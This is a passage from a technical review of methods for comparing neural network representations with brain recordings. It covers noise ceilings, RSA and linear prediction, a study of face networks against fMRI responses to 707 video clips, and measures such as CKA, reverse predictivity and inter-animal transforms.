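| 20 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.10 |

The last column shows why the upper bound is misleading on its own. For ten people whose RDMs are pure noise, the upper bound is 0.32 and the lower bound is zero. *Modeling short visual events through the BOLD moments video fMRI dataset* computes both bounds for ten people who watched short videos. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* uses only the lower bound, which makes its models look slightly closer to the ceiling than they are.

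According to Schütt and colleagues, researchers cannot reject a model that is not significantly below the ceiling, and would need more data to find its remaining faults. Nili and colleagues advise looking for a better model if the best one falls short of the ceiling, and improving the experiment if the best one reaches a ceiling that is far below 1.

Some studies average people's RDMs first and correlate the model with that average. The reliability of the average, which researchers often report as Cronbach's alpha, is

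$$\alpha=\frac{Nc}{1+(N-1)c}.$$

With 20 people and $c=0.25$, alpha is 0.87 and the ceiling is its square root, 0.93. A perfect model would reach that ceiling but would average only 0.5 against the 20 separate RDMs, so each score can be interpreted only relative to its own ceiling.

### Whose data set the ceiling

A ceiling can come from repeated measurements of one person, from other people's data or from a single other person. In the earlier example of telling personal differences from noise, a response was 20% shared with other people, 30% personal and 50% noise. Suppose a model correlates at 0.40 with one person's recording.

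| Ceiling | Highest score | The model's score as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| This person's own repeats | 0.71 | 57% |
| The part that people share | 0.45 | 89% |
| One other person's recording | 0.20 | 200% |

The first row, $\sqrt{0.5}$, counts everything reproducible in the person, including what is unique to them. The second, $\sqrt{0.2}$, counts only the shared part. The third is the plain correlation between two people's recordings, which is low because both contain noise and personal differences. The model is mediocre by the first standard, nearly perfect by the second and better than another person's recording by the third.

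Ceilings estimated from other people's data are particularly hard to interpret when researchers fit a separate linear map from the network to each person. The map can capture how that person's voxels mix the shared signals, which an average over other people can't. Maier and colleagues derived formulas for the common estimators and checked them on simulated data and three public datasets. When the recordings came from different people, the estimators generally settled below the true ceiling. One widely used method, which predicts a person's data from a growing pool of other people and extrapolates to an infinite pool, also underestimated the ceiling. This may explain why scores in some language studies exceed their ceilings.

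One recommendation is to report a range when only a low estimate of the ceiling is available. If a model scores 0.3 and the low estimate is 0.5, the true ceiling lies between 0.5 and 1, so the model achieves between 0.3 and 0.6 of what is possible.

RSA avoids this bias because it makes one prediction for everyone. But a ceiling can also be too high, because noise shared across recordings counts as signal. A fixed stimulus order can therefore raise the ceiling in the same way that it distorts RDMs.

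### Comparing a model with another brain

Correlations between people are also the basis of a proposed standard for the whole field. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers rank models against one another without saying when a model would be good enough. Under their test, a model passes when it differs from a brain no more than brains differ from one another. A model of a whole organism must also match the organism's behaviour, but researchers can apply the test to the activity of a single brain area.

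Let $X_i$ be the data from person $i$, $X_m$ the model's responses to the same stimuli, and $\mathcal{M}$ any chosen measure of distance. The test compares two sets of numbers:

$$\Delta_{\text{organism}}=\{\mathcal{M}(X_i,X_j): i\neq j\},\qquad \Delta_{\text{model}}=\{\mathcal{M}(X_m,X_i)\}.$$

The model passes if a statistical test, such as a rank-sum test, finds no significant difference between the two sets of distances and the model's are not systematically larger. Feather and colleagues leave the choice of measure open but want researchers to correct both sets for measurement noise.

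Models reportedly reach about 90% of the similarity between animals in monkey inferior temporal cortex and in mouse visual cortex, so these benchmarks are close to saturated. The best models fall far short in monkey dorsomedial frontal cortex, and RSA scores for human auditory cortex are clearly below the ceiling between participants.

One objection is that noisy comparisons between people set a low bar for models. In the example above, two people's recordings correlate at 0.20. A model has no noise of its own, so it can match that score by capturing only 20% of the variance in the shared pattern. Correcting for noise raises the correlation between people only to 0.40, because personal differences remain. A model then needs to capture 40% of the shared variance to do as well as another brain.

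Small samples weaken the test further. With three people and a symmetric measure, there are three distances between people and three between the model and a person. Even if all the model's distances are larger than those between people, a two-sided rank-sum test gives $p=0.1$, so no model can fail at the usual 5% level. The result would then depend entirely on the second condition. The distances between people are also not independent, because each person appears in several pairs.

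Feather and colleagues accept that limited data can make many models pass, but they attribute this to the datasets, not the test. They suggest measuring how the similarity between brains changes with more neurons, stimuli or repeats. In recordings from mouse visual cortex, similarity between animals was projected to approach 1 as the number of recorded units grew. If the similarity levels off below 1, the remaining gap reflects real individual differences. They also note that a model may score above the similarity between people because it resembles an average brain more than any single one.

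This reply is reasonable advice for future experiments, but passing the test on today's data means little unless the similarity between brains is high. A better reference also helps. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) compares profiles of scores across brain regions and, for each person, uses a reference profile averaged over pairs of other people, which is less noisy than a single pair. The models fall short of the brains. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) uses the comparison with other brains as only one of several tests and notes that it is not a settled standard. A model must first predict brain activity better than simple control features do, and in that study the controls accounted for the models' success.

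### Face networks and 707 videos

In *Modeling naturalistic face processing in humans with deep convolutional neural networks* (Jiahui, Feilong and colleagues, 2023), the choice of noise ceiling matters little because the networks fall short of every ceiling. The study also directly tests the embedding layer that face-recognition systems use as a bottleneck.

Twenty-one people watched 707 silent video clips in an fMRI scanner, each four seconds long and showing an unfamiliar person, usually in an interview. The faces varied widely in age, ethnicity, perceived gender, expression and head direction. The participants also watched about 50 minutes of *The Grand Budapest Hotel* in the scanner. Jiahui and colleagues computed the searchlight hyperalignment from responses to the film and applied it to responses to the clips. For each patch of cortex with a 10 mm radius, they built an RDM with 249,571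 distances and averaged it over the 21 people.

Jiahui and colleagues compared these RDMs with three networks trained on 5.8 million photographs of 85,742 people. They tested how often each network could tell whether two photographs showed the same person, a task where guessing is right half the time. ArcFace, a modern 100-layer network, was right 99.77% of the time, and versions of two older designs, AlexNet and VGG16, were right 98.75% and 98.45% of the time. ArcFace crops the face out of each video frame and turns it into 512 numbers. Jiahui and colleagues averaged these numbers over the 120 frames of a clip to get one pattern per clip.

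The brain data were fairly reliable. Cronbach's alpha for the average RDM was above 0.8 in early visual cortex and above 0.7 in some face-selective areas towards the back of the brain. It averaged about 0.4 over all face-selective areas and was between 0.1 and 0.4 in those further forward. In the face-selective areas towards the back, one person's response to a clip was closer to other people's responses to that clip than to their responses to a different clip over 80% of the time, where chance is 50%.

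The networks nevertheless matched the brain poorly. The 2021 preprint, *Not so fast*, reports correlations below 0.06 for ArcFace and an average below 0.08 for the other two networks. The published paper reports correlations of at most 0.1 for any layer in any face region. At the best locations, the networks and the brain shared at most 3% of the variance that the noise ceiling allows. The preprint calls the networks poor models of how people process moving faces, while the published paper puts more emphasis on what the intermediate layers capture.

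Jiahui and colleagues use alpha itself as the ceiling for a correlation, which understates the gap. An alpha of 0.7 allows a correlation of 0.84. With 21 people, it also implies that the RDMs of any two people correlate at only about 0.10, since

$$c=\frac{\alpha}{N-(N-1)\alpha}=\frac{0.7}{21-14}=0.10.$$

We can use these numbers to calculate how a network's correlation of 0.10 with the average RDM, the highest value consistent with the published paper, would compare with different noise ceilings.

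| What the network is compared with | Network's score | Ceiling | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average RDM, with a ceiling from its reliability | 0.10 | 0.84 | 12% |
| One person's RDM, with a ceiling from what people share | 0.04 | 0.32 | 12% |
| One person's RDM, with another person's RDM as the ceiling | 0.04 | 0.10 | 38% |

The network would fall short of even the most lenient of these standards, which is the closest to an uncorrected version of Feather and colleagues' test.

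### The 512-number embedding

The final embedding matched the brain much less closely than the layers before it. In face-selective regions, ArcFace's best intermediate layer correlated with the brain more than five times as strongly as its final layer, and the other two face networks showed the same pattern. The 26-unit speech layer, by contrast, matched cortex as well as the wider layer before it.

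Random differences between networks are an unlikely cause, because the three face networks had largely similar RDMs. The correlations between them were above 0.7 in the middle layers. In the final layers, they were 0.46 between ArcFace and AlexNet, 0.35 between ArcFace and VGG16, and 0.66 between AlexNet and VGG16. The networks had therefore learned similar arrangements of faces, which differ from the brain's.

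To find out what the layers represent, Jiahui and colleagues asked 39 online workers to arrange the clips by facial appearance. The arrangements depended mostly on perceived gender, then on age and ethnicity, and the intermediate layers of the face networks reflected the same three attributes. The final layers carried little of this information. That makes sense for networks trained to tell people apart, because knowing that two people are both young women does not help to distinguish them. A vector of 512 numbers has ample room for gender and age, so the training target is a more likely reason than the layer's width for the missing information.

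Jiahui and colleagues describe the match between the intermediate layers and the workers' arrangements as close to the ceiling, but their variance analysis suggests a bigger gap. The best layers of the face networks and two object-recognition networks together explained 27.5% of the variance in the arrangements, and the final layers explained 5.4%. The ceiling, also a value of alpha, was 0.74, so a model could explain up to about 74%.

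The researchers also tested whether the networks distinguish individual faces as people do. Another 100 workers rated the similarity of faces within four groups matched for gender, ethnicity, age, expression and head direction. No network layer's RDM correlated with these ratings above 0.04, although the ratings had a reliability of 0.86. The networks tell people apart extremely well, but apparently not by the features the workers used to judge similarity.

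### Explaining the gap

Jiahui and colleagues first ruled out some technical explanations. In case ArcFace weighted its features differently from the brain, they fitted a weighted linear map from those features to the brain responses, used it to predict responses to held-out clips, and built new RDMs from the predictions. The correlations remained about as low. Using patches with a radius of 15 or 20 mm raised the correlations only slightly, and ArcFace still accounted for less than 2% of the variance.

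They offer two main explanations. The first is that the networks learn only to identify people, whereas humans recognise a face in under 400 ms but keep watching it to follow its expression, gaze and speech and to judge the person's intentions. The second is that the networks receive static input. ArcFace processes each frame separately, and averaging over 120 frames discards their order, so the final pattern doesn't capture how the face moved.

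The narrow goal of identifying faces could explain why the fit drops towards the final layer, but not why the intermediate layers also fit poorly. Two networks trained to recognise objects matched the brain about as well as the face networks, and their final layers also fit worse than their intermediate ones. Training on face identification therefore did not cause the low scores by itself.

Static input is a more plausible reason for the low scores throughout, but the study does not isolate it. ArcFace also saw only a cropped and straightened face, while the participants saw the whole clip, including hair, clothes and background, and could look wherever they liked. Some of the brain's reliable geometry may reflect those things rather than faces. The clips ran one after another without gaps, so the slow responses to neighbouring clips must have overlapped. Jiahui and colleagues varied the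 order of the scanner runs between people, but if the clips within a run always came in the same order, the overlap would have made responses to the same pairs of clips more alike in everyone. That would raise the ceiling without adding information about faces.

An earlier study with still pictures found a closer match. In *Convergent evolution of face spaces across human face-selective neuronal groups* (2019), Grossman, Gaziv and colleagues recorded from electrodes inside the brains of epilepsy patients and found 96 face-selective contacts in 33 people. Each patient saw one or two of three sets of ten faces, with each face shown for a quarter or half of a second. For each set, they combined the responses of all the contacts into one pattern per face, then compared the distances between these patterns with the distances between the same faces in VGG-Face, a face-recognition network.

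The match was significant in the intermediate layers but not in the early layers or in the final layers that represent identity. It was significant in two sets and showed a weaker trend in the third, which had the fewest contacts. The match almost disappeared with an untrained copy of the network, while a network of the same design trained on objects matched about as well as VGG-Face. When VGG-Face received pictures of the same people turned about 90 degrees, and its responses were compared with the brain responses to the original pictures, the match vanished. The paper concludes that these brain areas represent how a picture of a face looks rather than whose face it is, although the patients were not tested with the turned pictures.

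In both studies, intermediate layers match face-selective cortex better than final ones do, and this does not require training on faces, but the studies differ on how strong the match is. Ten faces give only 45 distances, so a correlation must reach roughly 0.25 to be significant at the 5% level, even if we treat the distances as independent. The significant matches that Grossman and colleagues found must therefore have been much larger than the 0.1 limit in the video study.

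This fits the idea that networks model still pictures shown briefly better than moving faces, but effects detected in small studies also tend to be overestimated. With 45 distances, only a large correlation can be significant, and the largest correlation among many layers is partly luck. With 249,571 distances, even a correlation near 0.01 can be significant, so a match can be significant but very weak.

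The recordings also differed in ways that favour the electrodes. Grossman and colleagues measured fast electrical activity that closely follows the firing of nearby neurons, and chose contacts that responded strongly to faces. An fMRI patch contains every kind of signal in its area. However, Jiahui and colleagues cite another fMRI study that used three-second face videos and also found weak correlations. The cleanest test would be to show still frames from the 707 clips to the same people in the same scanner. If the correlations stayed below 0.1, motion would not be the main problem.

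Networks that process video allow a more direct test of the explanation based on static input, but the evidence from other kinds of moving scene is discouraging so far. Feather and colleagues report that models lag especially far behind people on complex dynamic tasks, such as predicting what will happen next in a scene. The best models from that line of work also predict activity in monkey dorsomedial frontal cortex much worse than another monkey's brain does. Moving input may therefore be necessary but not sufficient for modelling how people watch faces. A network trained only to identify people from video could still learn to ignore expressions and speech, since these change while the person stays the same.

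## Linear prediction and other measures of similarity

Linear prediction, the main alternative to RSA, predicts each voxel from a weighted sum of a layer's units. The weighted map that Jiahui and colleagues fitted from ArcFace's features to the brain is an example.

### Fitting and scoring the weights

Let $X$ hold a layer's responses to $n$ training stimuli in $k$ units, and let $y$ hold one voxel's responses to the same stimuli, with all means subtracted. Ridge regression, the usual method, chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

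$$\lVert y-Xw\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad w=(X^{T}X+\alpha I)^{-1}X^{T}y.$$

The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalizes large weights, which is necessary because layers often have more units than the experiment has stimuli. A 1,000-unit layer can usually fit any voxel's responses to 872 photographs exactly, including the noise, but those weights would predict responses to new photographs badly. The analyst tries several values of $\alpha$ on subsets of the training stimuli, keeps the best one, and only then predicts responses to the held-out stimuli. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses, often divided by the noise ceiling and then averaged over voxels.

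*Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) applied this procedure to recordings from monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex. The researchers fitted the weights on 80% of the pictures, scored them on the other 20%, and repeated this for ten random splits. They also predicted IT from recordings in V4, an earlier visual area, to compare the networks' predictions with those from another part of the brain.

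The ridge penalty makes the score depend on how strongly each unit varies. Suppose a layer has one unit, whose squared outputs sum to 10 over the training stimuli and whose products with the voxel's responses sum to 8. The best weight without a penalty is 0.8. With $\alpha=10$ it falls to 0.4, which halves the prediction. If the unit's outputs were ten times larger, the same penalty would shrink the prediction by only about 1%. In general, ridge regression multiplies each principal direction's contribution to the prediction by $\lambda/(\lambda+\alpha)$, where $\lambda$ is the sum of squares along that direction. Analysts often standardise the units first, but if the units are correlated, $\lambda$ still differs between directions.

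### Six measures and what they ignore

Four measures besides RSA and linear prediction recur in this literature or have close relatives in it. In the formulas below, $X$ is the stimulus-by-unit table and $Y$ is the stimulus-by-voxel table, both with column means subtracted.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), in its linear form, is

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\lVert X^{T}Y\rVert^2}{\lVert X^{T}X\rVert\,\lVert Y^{T}Y\rVert}.$$

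Linear CKA runs from 0 to 1. Its numerator is the sum of the products of corresponding entries in $XX^{T}$ and $YY^{T}$, which are tables of similarity between stimuli, so it is close to RSA with dot products in place of distances.

Procrustes shape distance uses the rotation from hyperalignment. The analyst scales both tables to have a sum of squares of 1, rotates one onto the other and measures the remaining distance, $\sqrt{2-2\sum_k\sigma_k}$, where the $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of $X^{T}Y$. CKA sums the squares of such singular values, so it gives more weight to the strongest shared directions.

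One-to-one matching pairs each unit with a different voxel so that the average correlation within pairs is as high as possible. If the numbers of units and voxels differ, soft matching lets a unit divide its weight among several voxels. Every unit has the same total weight, so each unit of a 26-unit layer would have to cover about nine voxels in a patch of 235.

Gromov–Wasserstein transport drops even the knowledge of which stimulus is which. Given two RDMs, $D$ and $D'$, it looks for a table $T$ of non-negative matching weights, with fixed row and column totals, that minimises

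$$\sum_{i,j,k,l}\big(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\big)^2\,T_{ik}\,T_{jl}.$$

The method matches stimuli $i$ and $j$ in one system to $k$ and $l$ in the other if the distance between $i$ and $j$ is about the same as the distance between $k$ and $l$. The analyst then counts how many stimuli were matched to themselves. The transport plans described earlier matched points on two people's cortex rather than stimuli.

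The example of the red and green cars and apples shows how far the measures can disagree. Person A's responses separate pictures by a distance of 3 for colour and 1 for kind of object, while the network weights the two features equally. The last column of the table compares person A with the network, assuming that each unit or voxel codes one feature and that ridge regression has no penalty.

| Measure | What it ignores | Network against person A |
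|---|---|---|
| RSA (Euclidean distances, Pearson's $r$) | Rotation, overall scale, a shift common to all patterns | 0.56 |
| Linear CKA | The same | 0.78 |
| Procrustes shape distance | The same | 0.46 (0 is identical) |
| Linear prediction from layer to brain | Any reversible linear mixing or stretching of the units, and anything in the layer that the brain lacks | 1.00 |
| One-to-one matching by correlation | The order of the units, and the scale and mean of each | 1.00 |
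| Gromov–Wasserstein matching | Which stimulus is which, and whatever the RDMs ignore | 8 of the 24 possible matchings fit equally well |

Only the first three measures detect that the network weights colour and kind differently from person A. If the network's units were rotated by 45 degrees, so that one coded colour plus kind and the other coded the difference between them, the one-to-one score would drop to 0.71 and the rest of the table would stay the same. Of the eight tied matchings in the last row, only one pairs every picture with itself. Because the four pictures form a square, distances alone cannot distinguish colour from kind. Larger sets of natural pictures are less symmetrical, so a successful match on such a set is strong evidence of shared geometry.

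Linear prediction also differs from the other measures in being one-directional, because the fit can give a layer's extra directions a weight of zero.

### Why the width of a layer matters

A 26-unit layer can linearly predict at most 26 dimensions of a region's responses, and how much it loses as a result depends on how the region's variance is spread. Suppose the responses fill 1,000 dimensions and the variance of the $j$-th strongest is proportional to $1/j$, roughly the shape that *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* cites for visual cortex. Even if the speech recogniser's 26 units captured exactly the 26 strongest dimensions, they could explain only 51% of the variance, while ArcFace's 512-number embedding could explain 91%. The limit is therefore mild for ArcFace, which supports the earlier conclusion that its final layer fitted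 badly because of its training and not its width.

Width also matters below this hard limit. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, measured how many dimensions a layer really uses by its effective dimensionality,

$$ED=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the layer's principal components. Three equal variances give an effective dimensionality of 3, and variances of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5.

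They computed effective dimensionality for 568 layers, mostly from ResNets, using 10,000 photographs. They then used each layer to predict human fMRI responses and the responses of 168 recording sites in monkey IT cortex to 3,200 pictures. Layers with higher effective dimensionality tended to predict held-out responses better, even after controlling for depth and the number of parameters.

Their explanation is partly statistical. A layer with hundreds of strong dimensions is more likely than a layer with one to contain dimensions that predict brain responses, and the regression picks them out. In their simulations, dimensionality could drive the score when models varied widely in dimensionality and were at least moderately likely to share dimensions with the brain. A high-dimensional layer may therefore score higher without being organised like the brain.

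Elmoznino and Bonner did not test narrow bottlenecks. They used only convolutional layers, which apply the same filters across the image, because the fully connected layers differed too much between models. They also warn against comparing effective dimensionality across very different designs. The trend they found was weaker when they did not first average each filter's output over the image.

Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, give a more exact account. They break the expected error of ridge regression into a sum over the layer's principal directions. Each direction is a pattern of values across the stimuli. After training on $p$ stimuli, the error as a share of the total response is

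$$E(p)=\sum_i W_i\,\frac{\kappa^2}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{1}{(p\lambda_i+\kappa)^2}.$$

$W_i$ is the share of the brain response that lies along direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the layer varies along that direction. In the theory, $\kappa$ and $\gamma$ are functions of the $\lambda_i$, the penalty and $p$.

A layer predicts well if the brain response lies mostly along directions in which the layer varies strongly. With $\kappa$ fixed at 1 and the middle factor ignored, a direction with $\lambda=1$ contributes almost no error after 100 training stimuli. A direction with $\lambda=0.01$ still has a quarter of its error after 100 stimuli and under 1% after 1,000. In a 26-unit layer, $\lambda_i$ is zero for all but 26 directions. Each direction with $\lambda_i=0$ contributes $W_i/(1-\gamma)$, which is at least $W_i$ however many stimuli the analyst adds, so the formula includes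 the hard limit that the layer's width imposes.

Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on 516 stages of 32 vision networks and recordings from four visual areas of monkeys. It predicted the measured errors with an $R^2$ of 0.97 in V4 and IT and 0.9 in V1 and V2, where there were only 135 stimuli. Effective dimensionality alone did not track the error well. This conflicts with Elmoznino and Bonner's finding, although both studies used IT responses to 3,200 pictures of objects. Canatar and colleagues used a wider range of designs and did not average over the image, and either choice could weaken the trend.

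To find out why some layers predicted the brain better, they combined the $\lambda_i$ of one layer with the $W_i$ of another and computed the hybrid's prediction error. Late layers predicted IT better than early ones because of their $W_i$, meaning that their directions lined up better with the brain's responses. Early layers predicted V1 better mainly because of their $\lambda_i$. Trained networks predicted IT better than untrained ones because training improved the $W_i$. Dimensionality therefore explains only part of why one layer predicts better than another, and how much it explains varies between brain areas.

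### Ranking a bottleneck against its neighbours

Linear prediction is biased against a bottleneck in comparisons with the layer before it. Suppose that each bottleneck unit outputs a weighted sum of the earlier layer's units, so that the bottleneck's activations are $H=XA$, where $X$ contains the earlier layer's activations and $A$ contains the weights. Any linear prediction from the bottleneck is then $HW=X(AW)$, which is also a linear prediction from the earlier layer, so with unlimited data the earlier layer cannot do worse. If the bottleneck units also apply a nonlinear function, this argument holds only for their summed inputs, but the earlier layer still has a large advantage.

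With limited data, the bottleneck can score higher because the regression has far fewer weights to estimate and the network may already have discarded directions irrelevant to the brain. Which layer scores highest may therefore depend on the number of training stimuli. Canatar and colleagues make the same point about model rankings in general, since directions with a small $\lambda_i$ start to help only when $p$ is large. A study that reports one score per layer, from one training set, cannot separate these effects.

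Two reasonable remedies are to plot scores across the full range of training-set sizes and to give every layer the same width. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) describes each of 162 vision networks by 50 dimensions before fitting ridge regression to IT recordings from two monkeys, who had seen the same 22,248 images. For the speech recogniser, an analyst could reduce the 1,000-unit layer to its 26 leading principal components and compare these with the 26 bottleneck units. If the bottleneck still predicted auditory cortex better, the network's training would have picked out directions relevant to cortical responses, since principal components are chosen only for their variance.

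RSA avoids some of this because it fits no weights, so it cannot discount a wide layer's irrelevant dimensions. This probably helps explain why Wingfield and colleagues' bottleneck matched cortex about as well as the 1,000-unit layer before it. A linear prediction study of the same data might well have ranked the wider layer first.

### Predicting the network from the brain

In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) use recordings from monkey IT cortex to predict each unit of a network. Forward prediction, from layer to brain, tests whether the layer contains what the brain area represents. In the reverse direction, information in the layer that the brain area lacks lowers the score.

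The researchers recorded responses to 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, cars and faces, against varied backgrounds. They also used 300 images in other styles, such as outlines and drawings, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), released when the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026. The best networks explained about 50% of the variance in the neurons' responses, but often contained many units whose activity could not be predicted from the neurons. Predictions between two monkeys were about equally good in both directions, so reversing the regression does not by itself explain the imbalance.

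*Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* puts a number on the reverse direction for one network of a type in which Muzellec and Kar found an especially large imbalance. The network, SimCLR, learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same photograph. Recordings from 168 IT sites explained only 12% of the variance in the units of one late layer. The paper combines the two directions with a formula from Muzellec and Kar,

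$$BPI=\frac{2R_{\text{fwd}}R_{\text{rev}}}{R_{\text{fwd}}+R_{\text{rev}}},$$

which stays low if either score is low. With 50% forward and 12% reverse, it gives 19%, while the plain average is 31%.

The researchers then retrained the network with an added penalty that concentrated the layer's variance in fewer dimensions. Reverse prediction rose from 12% to 29%, and the combined score rose from about 20% to 31%. They describe the loss in forward prediction as modest. But a combined score of 31% and a reverse score of 29% imply a forward score of about 33%, and the earlier scores imply that it started at something like 50% or 60%. Much of the gain in symmetry therefore seems to have come from predicting the brain less well, as one would expect after narrowing a layer.

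Some of the unpredictable units may also matter little to the network. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, recorded from 288 IT sites in two monkeys and compared the 10% of network units that matched IT best with the 10% that matched worst. In four networks of different designs, the best-matching units predicted the object-recognition performance of both people and monkeys more accurately. Muzellec and Kar take this as evidence that the shared part of the code is the part that guides behaviour. But some of the difference could arise because units that hardly respond to these images would be hard to predict from neurons and useless for predicting behaviour.

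In reverse prediction, where the recordings predict the layer, a few hundred sites can predict at most a few hundred dimensions of a layer that may have thousands, and noise in the recordings now affects the predictors. The comparison between monkeys partly controls for these limits because it uses the same sites as predictors, but sparse sampling would still most reduce the score of a layer that spreads its variance over many more dimensions than IT does.

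This makes reverse prediction better suited to a bottleneck layer than to a wide one. A patch of 235 voxels has more than enough dimensions to predict 26 units. If a region of auditory cortex represents the same things as Wingfield and colleagues' layer, it should predict nearly all of the layer's units. A unit that no region could predict may well represent something that the network uses and the brain does not, or something that MEG and fMRI cannot detect.

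### The maps needed between animals

Researchers have so far chosen between strict measures, such as one-to-one matching, and flexible ones, such as linear prediction, according to which differences each ignores. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) propose basing the choice on data. They look for the strictest set of functions that maps one animal's responses onto another's as accurately as possible, then use that set to map between a model and a brain in both directions. Under this comparison, a good model should be indistinguishable from another member of the species, an idea also found in the NeuroAI Turing Test of Feather and colleagues.

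They judge each candidate set of functions partly by whether it recognises brain areas. For one animal's responses in one area, let $a$ be the average dissimilarity to the same area in other animals, and $b$ the average dissimilarity to other areas. The silhouette score is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

A very strict measure might rate even the same area as quite different across animals, with $a=0.8$ and $b=0.9$, and would score 0.11. A moderately flexible measure with $a=0.2$ and $b=0.8$ would score 0.75, and a very flexible one that makes everything look alike, with $a=0.1$ and $b=0.2$, would score 0.5.

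Thobani and colleagues first tried this on simulated animals, which were copies of one network trained from different random starting weights. Linear regression between the same layers of two copies worked only moderately well. But the summed inputs to their units, before each unit applies its fixed function, were almost perfectly related by a linear map, so the copies were much more alike than the regression suggested. The function disrupted this linear relation, and the next layer's weights restored it.

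When two copies of a network mix the same features differently, their units can be linearly related before the activation function $f$ but not after it. If two units in one copy receive inputs $u$ and $v$, and two units in the other receive $u+v$ and $u-v$, the inputs are linearly related, but the outputs $f(u+v)$ and $f(u-v)$ are generally not weighted sums of $f(u)$ and $f(v)$. Thobani and colleagues therefore undo $f$, fit a linear map and apply $f$ again. This method predicted the other copy's responses about as well as a seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns, and it identified layers better than linear regression, soft matching or RSA did.

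In recordings from 31 mice shown 118 stimuli, an approximate version of this map again did best, followed by linear regression and then soft matching. In fMRI data from the Natural Scenes Dataset, covering seven visual areas and 1,000 images, ridge regression did best at predicting one person's responses from another's and at telling areas apart. Correcting for the units' function made no noticeable difference, perhaps because each voxel pools many neurons. Soft matching did poorly, and regressions that force most weights to zero were also less accurate.

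These results are evidence against strict unit-by-unit matching for fMRI. They are weaker evidence on whether the map between people should be able to stretch, because Thobani and colleagues did not test a pure rotation. In Marcos-Manchón and colleagues' retrieval test, a rotation did almost as well as regression, though only on encoded data. The simulated-animal results suggest scoring a bottleneck layer both before and after its units apply their activation function, since a linear map can relate one version to the brain better than the other.

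Mapping in both directions changed which models looked best. Thobani and colleagues tested networks trained with an extra rule that encourages neighbouring units to respond alike, as neighbouring patches of cortex do. Ridge regression from the networks to the brain barely separated these networks from ordinary ones, but regression from the brain to the networks separated them clearly and gave the highest scores at an intermediate strength of the rule. Among models of mouse cortex, soft matching separated the models more strongly than flexible maps did in the forward direction, from network to brain, and less strongly in reverse. The methods performed about equally when the two directions were averaged. They acknowledge that recording only a sample of neurons may affect the reverse scores.

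### Which dimensions a prediction recovers

Two sources can predict a region's response equally well while getting different parts of it right. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to identify those parts. The study used the 515 photographs that all eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset saw at least three times, and seven early to intermediate visual areas in each hemisphere (the upper and lower halves of V1, V2 and V3, plus hV4).

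The method first identifies which patterns of brain response are repeatable. For one person and area, the researchers randomly divide the repeats of each photograph into two halves and use low-rank ridge regression to predict the responses in each half from those in the other. Low rank means that the predicted patterns can vary in only a few directions. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions, then $QQ^{T}$ projects any response pattern onto them. The researchers average these projection matrices over 20 random splits and both directions of prediction to get a reference matrix. Each of its principal directions $u_j$ has a weight $\omega_j$ between 0 and 1, and a weight near 1 means that nearly every split recovered that direction.

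The researchers then predict the same person's responses from another source, which is either another person's brain or a network. For each reference direction, they compute the share that lies within the directions the source can predict, $c_j=\lVert Q_s^{T}u_j\rVert^2$, and average the shares over the leading $k$ directions:

$$C_k=\frac{\sum_{j\le k}\omega_j c_j}{\sum_{j\le k}\omega_j}.$$

If two directions have weights of 0.9 and 0.3, and a source fully recovers the first but only half of the second, $C_1$ is 1 and $C_2$ is 0.875.

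The repeatable responses were low-dimensional, with the first three directions holding 88.6% of the total weight on average. Data from other people's brains recovered 0.959 of the leading direction and an average of 0.868 across the first ten. By this measure, nearly everything repeatable in one person's early visual cortex can be recovered from another person's, although the weaker directions are recovered less well.

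Weak but real dimensions would have been hard to find, because each reference came from 103 held-out photographs and each regression could use at most 20 directions. The low number of dimensions may therefore be compatible with *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, which reports that people share very many dimensions after hyperalignment.

Nakamura and colleagues compared trained and untrained copies of ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-16 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. They selected the 29 pairs whose prediction accuracy differed by no more than 0.01. The average difference in accuracy was 0.0024, but the trained networks recovered more of the reference directions, with $C_k$, averaged over $k$ from 1 to 10, higher by 0.149 on average (95% interval 0.100 to 0.199).

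To judge whether such differences are large, they applied the same comparison to pairs of human brains that predicted a third person's brain about equally well. In 90% of those pairs, the recovery scores differed by less than 0.035. Of the 29 pairs of trained and untrained networks, 23 (79%) differed by more than that, and in 21 the trained network recovered more. An analyst who looked only at accuracy would have called these networks tied and might have concluded that training makes no difference to how well a network matches early visual cortex.

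Ties this close seem to have been uncommon. Eight people, two hemispheres, seven areas and four designs would allow 448 pairs if each combination supplied one, so the 79% applies only to a small and unusual subset. Pairs that share a network or a person are also not independent. The comparison across all targets supports the same conclusion, however. Trained networks exceeded the average of four untrained copies by 0.177, with a gap of 0.137 for the leading direction alone and 0.178 to 0.189 once more directions were included.

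A source counts as recovering a direction if its predictions can vary along it, even at the wrong moments, so recovery also does not measure accuracy along each direction. A source whose predictions span more directions will also tend to cover more of the reference. To control for this, Nakamura and colleagues gave every source the same rank of 2 or 3, and trained networks still did better. The researchers do not interpret the individual directions, which can swap places or blend when their weights are similar, and they describe the other brains as a reference, not as a definition of being brain-like.

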